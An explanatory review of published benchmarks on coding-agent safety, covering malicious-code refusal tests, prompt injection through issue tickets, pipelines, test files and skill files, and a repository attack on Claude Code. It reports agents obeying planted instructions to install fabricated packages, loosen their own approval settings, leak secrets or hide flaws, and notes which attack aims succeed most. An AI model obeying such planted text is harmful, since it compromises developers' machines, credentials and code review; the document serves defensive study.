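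OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Together with the verified-access programmes, which loosen refusals for approved accounts, this means the same model can now answer the same request differently depending on the user's account. A tester with an ordinary account would see only one of those answers, whatever prompts they used.

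Even if every company published percentages, they would be hard to compare unless the companies used the same requests and harness. Jones and colleagues did use the same requests and harness in their website tests, and found large differences between companies. But they tested older models and used different requests from Anthropic's, so their results can't be compared with Anthropic's 90%. The same is true of Gupta and colleagues' results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

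### What the older tests asked for

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious-code requests, identifies RMCBench (2024) as the first benchmark built to measure whether models resist such requests. RMCBench's developers tested 11 models, including ChatGPT-4, and found that they refused only 28.7% of requests overall. The models refused 40.4% of requests that described the malicious program in words, but only 11.5% of those that started from existing code. The lower rate is more worrying for coding agents, because they nearly always work with existing code.

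RedCode, a benchmark from the same period as RMCBench, tested agents that run code as well as write it, whereas RMCBench tested models that only write it. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, RedCode has 4,050 cases in which an agent is told to run something risky and 160 requests for harmful software. The researchers tested 19 models in three agent frameworks and ran the results in a sandbox to distinguish refusals from failed attempts. The agents were more likely to reject dangerous operations on the operating system than code with technical flaws. They were also more likely to reject a risky operation given as code than the same operation described in ordinary language.

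That last result differs from RMCBench, where starting from code led to fewer refusals, possibly because the two benchmarks used different tasks. The danger may be easier to notice in code that an agent is about to run, because the code shows exactly what will happen. A request to build on existing malicious code may look like routine programming.

RedCode's main concern was that more capable models, such as GPT-4, wrote more sophisticated and effective harmful software. Refusal rates don't capture this, since two models that each let through 10% of requests can pose very different dangers if one writes broken malware and the other writes working malware. AgentHarm, also from 2024, extended such testing to harmful agent tasks outside programming. All of these results describe models that companies have long since replaced, and they matter today mainly because later tests have borrowed the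 studies' prompts and methods.

In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) object that many collections mix requests for a harmful program with requests for an explanation of how such programs work. They point out that an explanation still leaves a person with work to do, while a coding model that complies with a request for a program can produce one that runs as written. A model that refused every request for an explanation but few requests for programs could still have a respectable overall refusal rate.

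Five language models labelled each of 6,675 prompts from eight collections as a request for code or for knowledge, with the majority deciding. They classed 4,748 as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge. At least four of the five judges agreed on 95% of the prompts. The panel also agreed with an earlier one on 94% of the 3,133 prompts both had labelled, so the distinction doesn't seem to depend much on which models make it. The service hosting one of the judges blocked 123 prompts under its content policy, although the judge only had to classify them.

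Young and Moody leave it to later work to measure how models respond to these prompts. Little of the older material in their collection suits coding agents. Only the 160 prompts from RedCode involve an agent taking a series of actions, and the other 98% ask for code in a single message. Neither label fits an agent very well. If a user tells an agent to delete a company's backups, the harm comes from the deletion, and any code involved may be trivial, so a third label for harmful actions would help.

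The collection also contains requests for which refusal isn't the best answer. One source, Scam2Prompt, contributes 1,377 innocent-looking programming requests that can lead a model to put a scam's web address into its code. An agent could handle such a request correctly by writing the program with a safe address, but a scorer that counted only refusals would mark that as a failure.

### When the user leaves out the purpose

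Most of the requests in Anthropic's malicious set presumably make the harm obvious, as a request for malware does. A careful attacker would leave out the harmful purpose. For example, a user might ask for a program that starts with the computer, records which applications are open and sends a summary to another machine every hour. Each part is routine programming, and the program could be a freelancer's time tracker or a way to spy on a partner, since the user hasn't said whose computer it is for.

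Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, tested similar requests. They divided cybersecurity into areas and subareas, and generated requests across all of them that never state a harmful aim. A group of language models then checked that carrying out each request would still produce something harmful. Xu and colleagues gave the resulting set of about 2,200 requests to nine agents in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

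Safety varied widely across areas of cybersecurity, so an agent's average depends heavily on which areas a test includes. This is another reason not to generalise from 61 prompts. An agent can also have a respectable average but rarely refuse in one area.

Xu and colleagues then compared agents' refusals after reading the prompt, before doing anything, with a per-step guardrail, a separate check that inspects each action as the agent proposes it. The guardrail caught significantly more of the harmful cases. This makes sense, because the steps contain information that the prompt leaves out. In the invented example above, the prompt doesn't specify whether the program will hide itself from the person using the computer, but the agent has to decide that when it writes the code.

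A meaningful share of harmful cases still got past the per-step check. If every step is legitimate in isolation, checking them one at a time may find nothing objectionable. The check also has to run throughout the job, and the agent may already have done some of the work before the check flags a problem.

Xu and colleagues therefore tried a method that needs less computation, called dry-run simulation. Before acting, the model works through the actions it would probably take and their consequences. This achieved a meaningful part of the improvement from the per-step check, so in some cases the models could foresee the harm but hadn't done so when deciding whether to start.

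These results have two limitations. Language models both wrote and checked the requests, so the dataset may lack the kinds of hidden harm that language models tend to miss. The main findings also cover only harmful requests. When a prompt contains no sign of bad intent, innocent users will often send something almost identical, so an agent that reasons more about possible consequences may start refusing the freelancer as well. A matching set of innocent requests, like the permitted half of Anthropic's test, would show how often that happens.

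A dry run also covers only the current task. A user can spread a harmful project over several sessions, none of which would produce an alarming result on its own. Most of the possible breaches that Trajectory Labs reported in Fable 5.1 were similar, in that no single request broke the rules. An agent with no memory of other sessions can't connect them, so the company has to look for patterns across an account.

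## What happens when an issue ticket carries a harmful instruction?

A coding agent can also cause harm when its user intends none, if the ticket it is working on contains a stranger's harmful instruction. The success rate of these attacks varies widely across published tests. In one, three popular agents obeyed two thirds of the time, and in another, six recent models resisted every attack that arrived in a ticket. Much of the variation seems to come from what the planted instructions asked for.

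### Which sentences in a ticket count as orders?

The rule that outside text is information, not orders, works fairly well for web pages the agent looks up during a task. Tickets are harder because a user who says "fix this ticket" gives whoever wrote it some say over what the agent does, without specifying how much.

Suppose the person who filed the ticket about invoice dates writes that the bug appears only when a certain add-on package is installed. That person may be a customer who uses the package, or someone who has published a malicious package under that name. Under OpenAI's rules, the agent should ignore unrelated instructions and ask about ones that could do serious damage. But installing the package is a sensible way to reproduce the bug, so it is related to the task, and installing packages is so routine that few users would want an agent that asked every time. The agent would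 do better to check something outside the ticket, such as whether the project already uses the package.

Some harmful instructions concern only how to fix the reported problem. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* studies tickets whose advice leads an agent to write a patch that solves the problem but contains a security flaw. The advice could come from an attacker or from a well-meaning developer who copied bad code, and the agent can't tell which. The agent has to recognise that the code is unsafe, because checking for instructions unrelated to the task won't catch advice about the fix.

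A ticket may also have several authors, since other people can usually comment on it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) showed that a stranger's comment could get Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to run the stranger's code on a developer's machine. The comment looked like it offered a solution, and the developer had only asked for a fix to the error in the ticket.

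### The test behind the 79% figure

In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex Desktop and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They turned six genuine tickets from two open-source projects, SymPy (algebra) and requests (fetching web pages), into 696 malicious variants by combining four harmful aims with six placements and varying details such as language and formatting. They ran each variant on six combinations of agent and model, for 4,176 runs. The agents took the harmful action in 2,776 of them (66.5%), according to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*.

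The often-quoted 79% is the average rate at which Codex Desktop alone obeyed the harmful instruction. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a summary of the paper, breaks it down into 84.8% with GPT-5.3 Codex and 73.6% with GPT-5.4. Claude Code obeyed in 41.1% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cursor, which can run models from both companies, obeyed at exactly the same rates as those agents when it used GPT-5.3 Codex (84.8%) and Sonnet 4.6 (41.1%). The 79% therefore reflects the two OpenAI models more than Codex Desktop.

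The aim of the instruction made an even larger difference:

| Aim of the planted instruction | Obeyed, all models | Obeyed, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Install a fabricated package | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Weaken the agent's own rules or approval settings | 84.7% | 69.4% |
| Leave a hidden script that runs again later | 59.8% | 0% |
| Overload the computer | 24.9% | 0% |

The Sonnet 4.6 figures probably cover only part of the runs, because they average 38% and the model's overall rate was 41%. The averages for all models do match the headline figure: (96.6 + 84.7 + 59.8 + 24.9) / 4 = 66.5. That figure therefore depends on giving the four aims equal weight. It would have been 97% if the benchmark had included only package installations, and 25% if it had included only attempts to overload the computer.

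Agents mostly obeyed when the action resembled everyday programming, which makes the package result understandable and somewhat forgivable. The settings result is harder to excuse, because a bug in an algebra program is no reason to change whether the agent asks for approval. Under OpenAI's own rules, the agent should have ignored the instruction as unrelated.

Where the instruction was placed mattered much less. It succeeded 72.2% of the time in the body of the ticket, and equally often in a ticket comment, a PDF attachment, a linked website or a code comment, but only 16.7% of the time in alt-text, the written description attached to an image. Vaughan reports that the model explicitly refused in 82.9% of the 1,400 runs in which the attack failed, and treated the source, usually alt-text, as untrusted in the other 17.1%. The harness did not block the attack in any of these runs.

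So models can take the source of an instruction into account, but they rarely did so for a ticket. Marking outside text as data didn't help either, probably because the markers only show where the text came from, and the user has already asked the model to act on text from that source.

Results were identical across five placements, and translating the instruction or changing its formatting made no measurable difference, so many of the 696 variants were probably near-repeats of one another. The margin of error on 66.5% would be about ±1.4 points if all 4,176 runs were independent, but the real uncertainty about other tickets must be much larger because there were an average of 116 variants per original ticket. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, also points out that every run used the same request from the developer, and warns against treating the results as a ranking of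 companies.

The 66.5% figure covers only malicious tickets. An agent that refused to install anything would have avoided the most successful attack but would also have failed on every legitimate ticket that needed a new package.

### Three scores instead of one

*CodeIPI*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation collection, checks for that kind of failure. Each of its 45 tasks gives the agent a legitimate bug to fix, and 35 also contain a planted instruction in the ticket, a code comment, the project's README or a configuration file. These instructions tell the agent to leak data, run an attacker's code or make a change that persists after the session.

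The benchmark scores resistance, task completion and detection separately. To measure resistance, it plants dummy secrets and checks the agent's output for them, searches the agent's commands for a marker unique to each attack, and compares the project's files before and after the run. It uses a language model only to score detection, which requires the agent to explicitly flag the attack. Inspect Evals also reports a combined score, the share of tasks in which the agent fixed the bug without obeying a planted instruction. The counts below are calculated from its percentages.

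| Model | Obeyed, of 35 | Fixed the bug, of 45 | Flagged the attack, of 35 | Combined score, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 41 | 0 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 45 | 1 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 33 | 0 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 45 | 0 | 34 |

Claude Sonnet 4 ranks third on the combined score, well ahead of GPT-4o, although it obeyed more than twice as many planted instructions. Its perfect record on bugs raises the combined score enough to obscure the worst security result in the table. Maintainers who receive tickets from strangers would need the separate resistance score to see this weakness.

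GPT-4o's resistance may partly reflect its failures at fixing bugs. Its combined score is five lower than the number of bugs it fixed, so it fixed the bug in all five runs where it obeyed the instruction. It didn't obey in any of the 12 runs where it failed to fix the bug, so up to 12 of its 30 successes at resisting may just be runs that went badly.

No model refused any of the ten clean tasks, so general reluctance doesn't explain the resistance. Ten tasks can't rule out occasional over-refusal, though.

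Placement mattered more here than in *IssueTrojanBench*. The four models for which Inspect Evals reports results by placement (all but GPT-4o-mini) obeyed 9 of 40 instructions in tickets, 9 of 40 in code comments, 2 of 20 in configuration files and 1 of 40 in READMEs. Inspect Evals suggests that text closely related to the task is harder to resist because the agent has to read it carefully to do its job. Sonnet 4 obeyed 5 of its 10 ticket instructions, while the other three models obeyed 4 of 30.

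The published results date from April 9, 2026. Five days later, Inspect Evals fixed the scorer for data leaks, which had not checked the agent's tool output for the dummy secrets. Fifteen of the 35 planted instructions are meant to cause leaks, so the earlier scorer may have counted some leaks as cases where the agent resisted.

### When a stranger can start the agent

Some projects use a build pipeline to pass tickets to a coding agent automatically. Build pipelines are automated sequences that run when something happens in a project, for instance to test a proposed change or publish a new version. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer ready-made components that add a coding agent to pipelines on GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting code. The agent might sort new tickets, review proposed changes or repair failing tests. A September 2026 search reported in *GitInject* found about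 30,300 pipeline files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's component, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

Outsiders can trigger these agents because open-source projects let anyone open a ticket or propose a change, and either event can start the pipeline. In one tested setup, anyone could start Cline, an open-source coding agent, by mentioning it in a comment. GitHub can require a maintainer to approve each run that an outsider triggers. This blocks the attack if the maintainer refuses, but requiring approval also means the agent no longer works automatically.

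A running agent may hold a temporary credential that lets it change the project, and it can often run commands and post public comments. An attacker who can't read the project's secrets may try to get the agent to publish them.

Even an agent with few permissions can cause harm if other programs rely on its output. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines 1,033 AI-assisted pipeline components and describes two routes for an attack. In the first, a stranger's text reaches the agent's prompt and influences the agent's actions. In the second, the text influences the agent's output, which a later script uses. A model that refuses to run dangerous commands offers little protection against the second route, because the script runs them.

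*GitInject* tested eleven attacks in real pipelines on temporary GitHub projects, running each attack five times per model. Two of the attacks arrived in tickets and were tried on seven models. One was meant to steal the project's credential, and it failed in every run. The other was meant to reveal the owner's private projects, and it succeeded only against Cline running GPT-4o-mini, which revealed them in all five runs. The other six models were from the Claude and Gemini families.

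An attack that failed in all five runs could still have a success rate of up to 43%, using a 95% confidence interval. A far lower rate would be worth the effort for an attacker who can open tickets for free.

Proposed changes were more dangerous than tickets, mainly because they can include their own rules file. Some pipelines load the outsider's file as if the project's maintainers had written it. Seven of the nine models tested obeyed both attacks placed in the rules file, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. The researchers repeated two attacks on Claude Code on GitLab and found the same difference between the rules file and the description of the change as on GitHub. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the credential theft also worked from the description. The researchers suspect that the agent there doesn't separate the two sources, but they didn't verify this.

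Some of the attacks gave the agent no harmful command to refuse. One persuaded a reviewing agent not to mention a security flaw in a proposed change. Another used an oversized description to run up the owner's bill, which came to $1.11 per proposed change when the agent complied and still $0.32 when it refused.

The researchers also tested defences against the nine attacks that used proposed changes, all of which succeeded when there was no defence. Keeping the project's credential out of the files that the agent can read stopped three of them, and the agent still completed all five legitimate review tasks. Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine, but the agent then completed only four of the five tasks, and outsiders, whom automated review was meant to serve, no longer received it.

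### Why the results differ so much

| | *IssueTrojanBench* | *CodeIPI* | *GitInject* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Three commercial agents working on tickets | A simple agent with two tools and no network | Real build pipelines that outsiders can trigger |
| Size | 696 variants of six tickets | 35 planted instructions, 10 clean tasks | 11 attacks, five runs each per model |
| What counts as a successful attack | The agent takes the harmful action | The agent tries, even if the network block stops it | A leak, a corrupted review or a cost to the owner |
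| Main weakness | Few original tickets | Few tasks, older models | Few attacks, only two in tickets |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed the harmful instruction 41% of the time in *IssueTrojanBench* but 4 times out of 35 (11%) in *CodeIPI*. The margin of error on *CodeIPI*, the smaller test, is about ±11 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

The choice of aims probably explains much of it. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Sonnet 4.6 failed only on package installations and changes to the agent's settings, and it blocked every hidden script. *CodeIPI* concentrates on more obviously hostile aims, such as leaking secrets. Its defensive instruction may also have helped, and rerunning the benchmark without that instruction, which the software allows, would show how much. The choice of aims may also explain the results in *GitInject*, where both ticket attacks contained requests that would be out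 of place in a bug report.

If this is right, recent models are fairly good at refusing planted instructions that look like theft or sabotage, but poor at refusing those that look like routine maintenance. A low success rate for attacks that steal secrets would be weak evidence that an agent is safe with strangers' tickets, since an attacker can ask for a package installation instead.

*GitInject* tests attacks in real pipelines, so it also shows what happens after the model decides. It ported a set of these attacks to three older benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. Of the 14 attacks that worked in real pipelines, one benchmark caught four and the other two caught none, because they didn't reproduce details such as where a pipeline stores its credential. Real pipelines also stopped attacks that might have seemed dangerous in a simulation. One attack, planted in the error messages of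 a failing test, worked five times out of five from the project owner's account, but the pipeline never started when the attack came from an outsider's account.

Live pipelines are slow and expensive to test, which helps explain why *GitInject* has only eleven attacks. They also make it harder to tell how much of a result comes from the model's judgement and how much from the protection around it. *CodeIPI* is better suited to comparing models. Like *CodeIPI*, *RepoGuardBench* measures both bug fixing and resistance to injected instructions, using 94 repair tasks and small open-weight models.

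Developers have since replaced the models used in all three tests. *IssueTrojanBench* and *CodeIPI* also relied on attacks written in advance. An attacker whose first ticket fails can open another with different wording, so these success rates may understate how often a persistent attacker could succeed against the same models.

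## What happens when the harmful instruction sits in tests, settings or other project files?

A ticket does no harm until the agent acts on it, but many of a project's own files are riskier because they run as programs. When an agent installs a project or runs its tests, the computer executes whatever the relevant files contain, even if the model has never read them. The model can refuse only if it reads the files first and recognises that their contents are harmful.

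### How each kind of file reaches the model

Most project files reach the model as tool results, when the agent opens them. Rules files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, are usually loaded earlier and carry more authority. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads these files before doing any work and joins them in order from the project's top folder down. A file closer to the folder where the user started Codex overrides earlier ones because it comes later in the prompt. Claude Code joins its CLAUDE.md files in a similar order and passes them to the model as a user message. Anthropic describes them as context rather than enforced configuration, meaning Claude tries to follow them but may not. Claude Code loads rules files in subfolders only when Claude reads something there, so a malicious one planted there can enter the context halfway through a job.

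| File | When the model sees it | Authority as instructions | Does it run as code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | If the agent opens them | None | Yes, whenever the tests run |
| Build settings | If the agent opens them | None | Often, during installation |
| Documentation | If the agent opens it | Guides relevant work | No, but it lists commands to run |
| Rules file | At the start, or on reaching a subfolder | Standing instructions | No |
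| Skill file | When the user calls it or it seems relevant | Instructions for one kind of task | It can include scripts |
| Harness settings | Possibly never | The harness applies them directly | Some start commands automatically |

The same text can gain authority depending on how the agent loads it. An agent normally reads a README as a tool result, but if a CLAUDE.md file imports the README, Claude Code loads it with the standing instructions.

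Rules files also normally contain orders, so a planted order doesn't stand out. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, found at least one rule in 98.2% of projects' instructions. Claude Code has supported AGENTS.md since September 18, 2026. By default, it reads that file when it finds no CLAUDE.md (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026), so a single poisoned AGENTS.md can now reach users of both Codex and Claude Code. Liu, Zhao and colleagues studied attacks through the rules files of AI code editors in *"Your AI, My Shell"* (September 2025).

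Skill files load only when relevant, while AGENTS.md is always on, according to Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex. For any limit that has to hold, the guide recommends using the harness's settings instead.

A Claude Code project's settings can define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed points in a session. Hooks don't need the model's agreement to run, which makes them useful to both defenders and attackers. Claude Code runs a project's hooks only after the user accepts a prompt to trust the folder, so it is up to the user to refuse harmful ones.

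### Twenty poisoned projects

*Beyond the Payload* tested what happens when a developer downloads a project that an attacker has already altered. The researchers, most of them at Zhejiang University, chose 20 popular GitHub projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. These included React, a library for building web pages, and Mbed TLS, an encryption library. Each project needed a test suite, a build settings file and two resolved tickets, one for a bug and one for a new feature. The researchers started with the most-starred projects, then picked a mix of sizes and purposes so that web tools wouldn't dominate.

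Each project supplied four tasks: install it, run its tests and make sure they pass, fix a bug, and add a feature. The researchers planted harmful code in the build settings for the installation task and in a test file for the other three. The code was always written to send a file from the user's machine to the attacker. In half of the runs it was in plain view in the altered file, and in the other half that file called a script stored deeper in the project.

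To learn how people talk to coding agents, the researchers collected 1,296 prompts from screenshots on X and the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. They kept 635 after removing near-duplicates, prompts in other languages, and prompts that were too short or too long. A language model scored each prompt on qualities such as directness, vagueness and typing errors, and the researchers used the scores to group the prompts into 15 styles. After a trial, they kept the three styles whose attack results differed most from a plain baseline. One was chatty and vague, one was extremely short, and one was full of typos. A language model then rewrote each task in each style.

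A mock server stood in for the attacker's machine and recorded any secrets it received, while GPT-4o classified each transcript by whether the agent had raised an alert. Two people checked 192 of the transcripts and found 20 alerts. GPT-4o also counted 20, but it missed three real alerts and counted three that the agent hadn't raised.

The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, about 480 per task. Codex had full autonomy, so no user could stop it by declining an approval prompt.

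| Task | Location of the harmful code | Secret leaked | Agent raised an alert | Task done, nothing leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
| Install the project | Build settings | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |

Codex leaked the secret most often when running the tests, and it raised an alert in fewer than one in ten of those runs. It raised alerts even less often when fixing bugs or adding features, but it also leaked the secret far less. Codex completed the task in 68.7% of the test runs. Subtracting those it completed safely leaves about a third of all test runs, in which it completed the task but also leaked the secret.

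### Why test files get past the agent

Codex usually looked at the planted code before running it. Without skill or rules files, it read the altered file in 72% of test runs and 86% of installations. After reading it, Codex leaked the secret in 51% of the test runs and raised an alert in 11%. In the installations, it leaked the secret in 26% and raised an alert in 36%.

The researchers think the agent treats build settings as something to inspect and test files as tools to use. Their example is axios, a JavaScript project for sending web requests. During installation, Codex flagged a suspicious entry in the build settings before anything ran. When asked to run the tests, it mistook the planted code for part of the test tooling and kept making fixes and rerunning the tests.

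The task and the type of file changed together here, so either could explain the difference. Comparing test runs with bug fixes keeps the file type the same, because the code was in a test file in both cases. Leaks fell from 45.5% in test runs to 8.6% in bug fixes, but alerts also fell, to 1.3%. Codex therefore seems to have been safer when fixing bugs mainly because it ran less of the poisoned code, rather than because it showed better judgement. That protection might disappear if fixing a bug required running the full test suite.

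Some leaks happened without the model reading the altered file. The published percentages imply that in the runs without skill or rules files, installing projects and running tests produced 119 leaks, and that Codex hadn't read the file in 23 of them. Training a model to recognise malicious code wouldn't have prevented those 23 leaks unless it also learned to check the files before running anything.

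### The same model in another harness

The researchers repeated the runs without skill or rules files using other agents. The table shows results for the installation task with the baseline phrasing, then averages over all tasks and phrasings. The run counts and intervals are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent and model | Leaks when installing, baseline phrasing | 95% interval | Leaks, all runs | Alerts, all runs |
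|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 13 of 42 (31.0%) | 19–46% | 22.6% | 10.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 14–40% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 6 of 35 (17.1%) | 8–33% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 36 (5.6%) | 2–18% | 6.6% | 8.5% |

Around 40 runs per setup are enough to separate the extremes, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code, because the 25-point gap between them exceeds its margin of error of about ±16 points. They aren't enough to show that OpenCode was safer than Codex with the same model, because that 14-point gap is within its margin of ±19. The true margins are probably wider, since each set of runs covers only 20 projects, with two versions of the attack in each.

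The averages over all runs, each covering more than 600 runs, are much stronger evidence that the harness matters. GPT-5.4 leaked the secret about a third as often in OpenCode as in Codex, while upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 within Codex made almost no difference.

OpenCode also raised fewer alerts than Codex, so greater vigilance doesn't explain its lower leak rate. It may have leaked less because it did less. In the researchers' inventory of runs, Codex succeeded at 36.8% of tasks and OpenCode at 20.6%, both with GPT-5.4. But the gap in leaks was proportionally larger than the gap in completed tasks, so some of the difference may be real protection.

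However, these success rates are hard to trust. The same inventory lists no completed tasks for Claude Code in 610 runs, which seems more likely to be a scoring error than a failure to install any project. Another table in the paper gives Codex a success rate of 64.3% in the same condition. Until someone resolves this, Claude Code's low leak rate could mean either that it resisted the attack or that it got less done. The agents also differ in both model and harness, so the comparison can't show which one explains the difference in leak rates.

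### Does the user's phrasing matter?

Phrasing had a small effect. In the main Codex experiment, the leak rate ranged from 20.5% with the very short prompts to 26.5% with the typo-filled ones, compared with 25.8% for the baseline. Only the short prompts differed significantly from the baseline (p = 0.036), and that difference would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three styles. The researchers had also picked the three styles because they gave unusual results in the trial, which used part of the same benchmark. Selecting styles this way tends to exaggerate differences.

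The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the effect of short prompts. According to one passage, a vague request makes the agent explore more thoroughly and discover the poisoned file. According to another, the agent does less work and never reaches the file. The second explanation fits the evidence better. In the paper's example, the agent made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands with the baseline prompt, compared with 37 and two with the short prompt. Across the experiment, short prompts also lowered the alert rate and the task success rate. The share of runs that were both safe and useful hardly changed (42.5% with the baseline, 40.5% with short prompts), so short prompts offer little protection.

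In Claude Code, the four phrasings led to 9, 10, 9 and 12 leaks in about 150 runs each. The researchers describe the ranking of phrasings as broadly stable across agents, but differences of one to three runs are too small to establish that.

The content of the user's request therefore matters far more than its wording. Adding skill files with explicit security rules also barely changed Codex's overall leak rate (22.3%, compared with 22.6% without any files), though it raised the alert rate from 10.5% to 14.8%. Some of those alerts came too late to stop the leak. Other evidence also suggests that written rules have a limited effect. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a system in which agents complied with rules 67.0% of the time when the rules were only in the prompt, and 88.3% when software outside the model checked them.

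### Skipping a step without seeing the danger

Poisoned tests work because the agent runs them as part of its job. A skill file can add a harmful step to that job. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often trust these files as much as their own code. Developers download them from public marketplaces or copy them from other projects, usually without a security review. The paper cites a survey that checked 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious.

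Yang and colleagues took 471 attack commands from a public library that security teams use to test their defences. Each of six language models wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file listed the harmful command as a setup step alongside legitimate skills. The researchers gave the files to Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, the two agents available at Transurban, a toll-road company where some of them work. They asked each agent to build a simple web app and let it act without approval.

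Across 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI accepted the planted step in about 96% and Qwen Code in 72–74%. Which model had written the description made little difference. But these percentages count how often the agent said it intended to run the command. The researchers could confirm that the command actually ran in only one case, partly because they stopped every run after two minutes and used a restrictive sandbox. The 96% therefore isn't comparable with the leak rates above, which count only runs where the secret arrived.

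The Qwen Code figure is also less certain than it looks. The three language models that judged the transcripts would individually have put its rate at 95%, 72% and 22%. Qwen Code often mentioned the setup step, then moved on to the app without making clear whether it intended to run that step. One of the researchers labelled a sample of the disputed transcripts without seeing the judges' votes, which gave an estimate of 71%, with a range of 66% to 76%.

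In the remaining 843 runs, the agent didn't commit to the planted step, for these reasons:

| What the agent did | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the step | 44 | 377 |
| Mentioned it, but neither refused nor committed to it | 50 | 186 |
| Recognised it as dangerous and declined | 17 | 95 |
| Declined because it had nothing to do with the app | 0 | 74 |

Only 112 runs (1.99%) contained an explicit refusal on safety grounds. About a quarter of the attacks on Qwen Code failed, but it recognised the danger in just 95 of its 2,813 runs (3.4%), so the attack success rate alone would overstate how often it resists attacks.

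The 74 off-task refusals are better than nothing. Under OpenAI's published rules, agents should ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task, and Qwen Code did that. But this protection works only when the planted step doesn't fit the user's request, and a later request can make it fit. For example, a skill file for the invoicing program might contain a step that installs a scheduled job, which secretly copies customer records. An agent that is fixing the date display may skip the step as irrelevant. If the user later asks the agent to send invoices automatically every night, the task requires a scheduled job. The agent has learned nothing from the first session that would stop it from following the step, and the user has received no warning.

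An attacker can also choose a step that fits the jobs people usually give agents. Qwen Code's results suggest how much this could help. It accepted 84.7% of the commands meant to avoid detection, which the researchers say often resemble routine administration, but 38.5% of those meant to send data out of the system. Gemini CLI accepted at least 87.9% of the commands of each type.

The study probably made compliance more likely than in ordinary use, because the user's request told the agent to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps. It used one task and one way of presenting the harmful step. It also reports no comparison with harmless setup steps, so an agent that skipped every setup step would score perfectly. Explicit refusals are more informative than skipped steps, because they show that the agent distinguished a dangerous step from a normal one.

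### When the files contain nothing harmful

Yang and colleagues propose scanning skill files before an agent loads them, and some harnesses already scan their rules files. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines the source code of eleven systems. One of them, Hermes, searches every rules file for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any.

Scanning can only find what is in the files. In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated an attack in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* using a project that contained no malicious code. They published it through 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty platform for generative AI (The Decoder, *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification*). A developer asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. Claude Code met a routine error during setup and applied the project's documented fix. The fix fetched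 the malicious code from a source the attacker controlled and ran it, giving the attacker control of the machine with the developer's own access.

The attack looked ordinary at each point where a safeguard might have caught it. The project's files contained a normal-looking setup script, the network traffic looked like a routine lookup, and Claude Code was following documented instructions. The attacker could also replace the harmful part at any time without touching the project, so a project could become dangerous after passing inspection.

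This limits every defence that works by reading files, including human code review, automated scanners and the model's own judgement, because none of them can detect code that isn't there yet. Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack seems too strong, because a careful reader could notice that the setup script runs whatever it receives from outside and treat that as a warning sign. But many legitimate installers also download and run code, so a scanner that blocked them all would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

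Their account describes a single demonstration and gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on Claude Code. The weakness isn't specific to AI, since a programmer in a hurry might run the same documented fix. But when an agent runs it, the programmer loses the chance to become suspicious first.

Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users what a setup command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. The harness would then have to run the same content it showed, because fetching it again could return something different. Users would also have to understand that content, which may be difficult for people who used an agent to avoid dealing with the setup.

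## How well do the newest models hold against attackers who keep trying?

How well the newest models hold depends more on the attacker than on the model. When Gray Swan tried a fixed set of attacks that had worked on other models, Claude Fable 5.1 almost never followed a planted instruction in a coding task, even when the attacker had 15 attempts. When Gray Swan used an automated attacker that had practised on the test scenarios, more than half of attempts succeeded. Most of the tests in the last two sections also used fixed attacks, which the researchers wrote in advance.

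### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a model

A fixed set of attacks consists of those that worked on earlier models. The developer of a new model may have already trained it on those attacks or similar ones. If so, a low success rate shows that the old attacks no longer work, but it is weak evidence that the model will resist attacks nobody has written yet.

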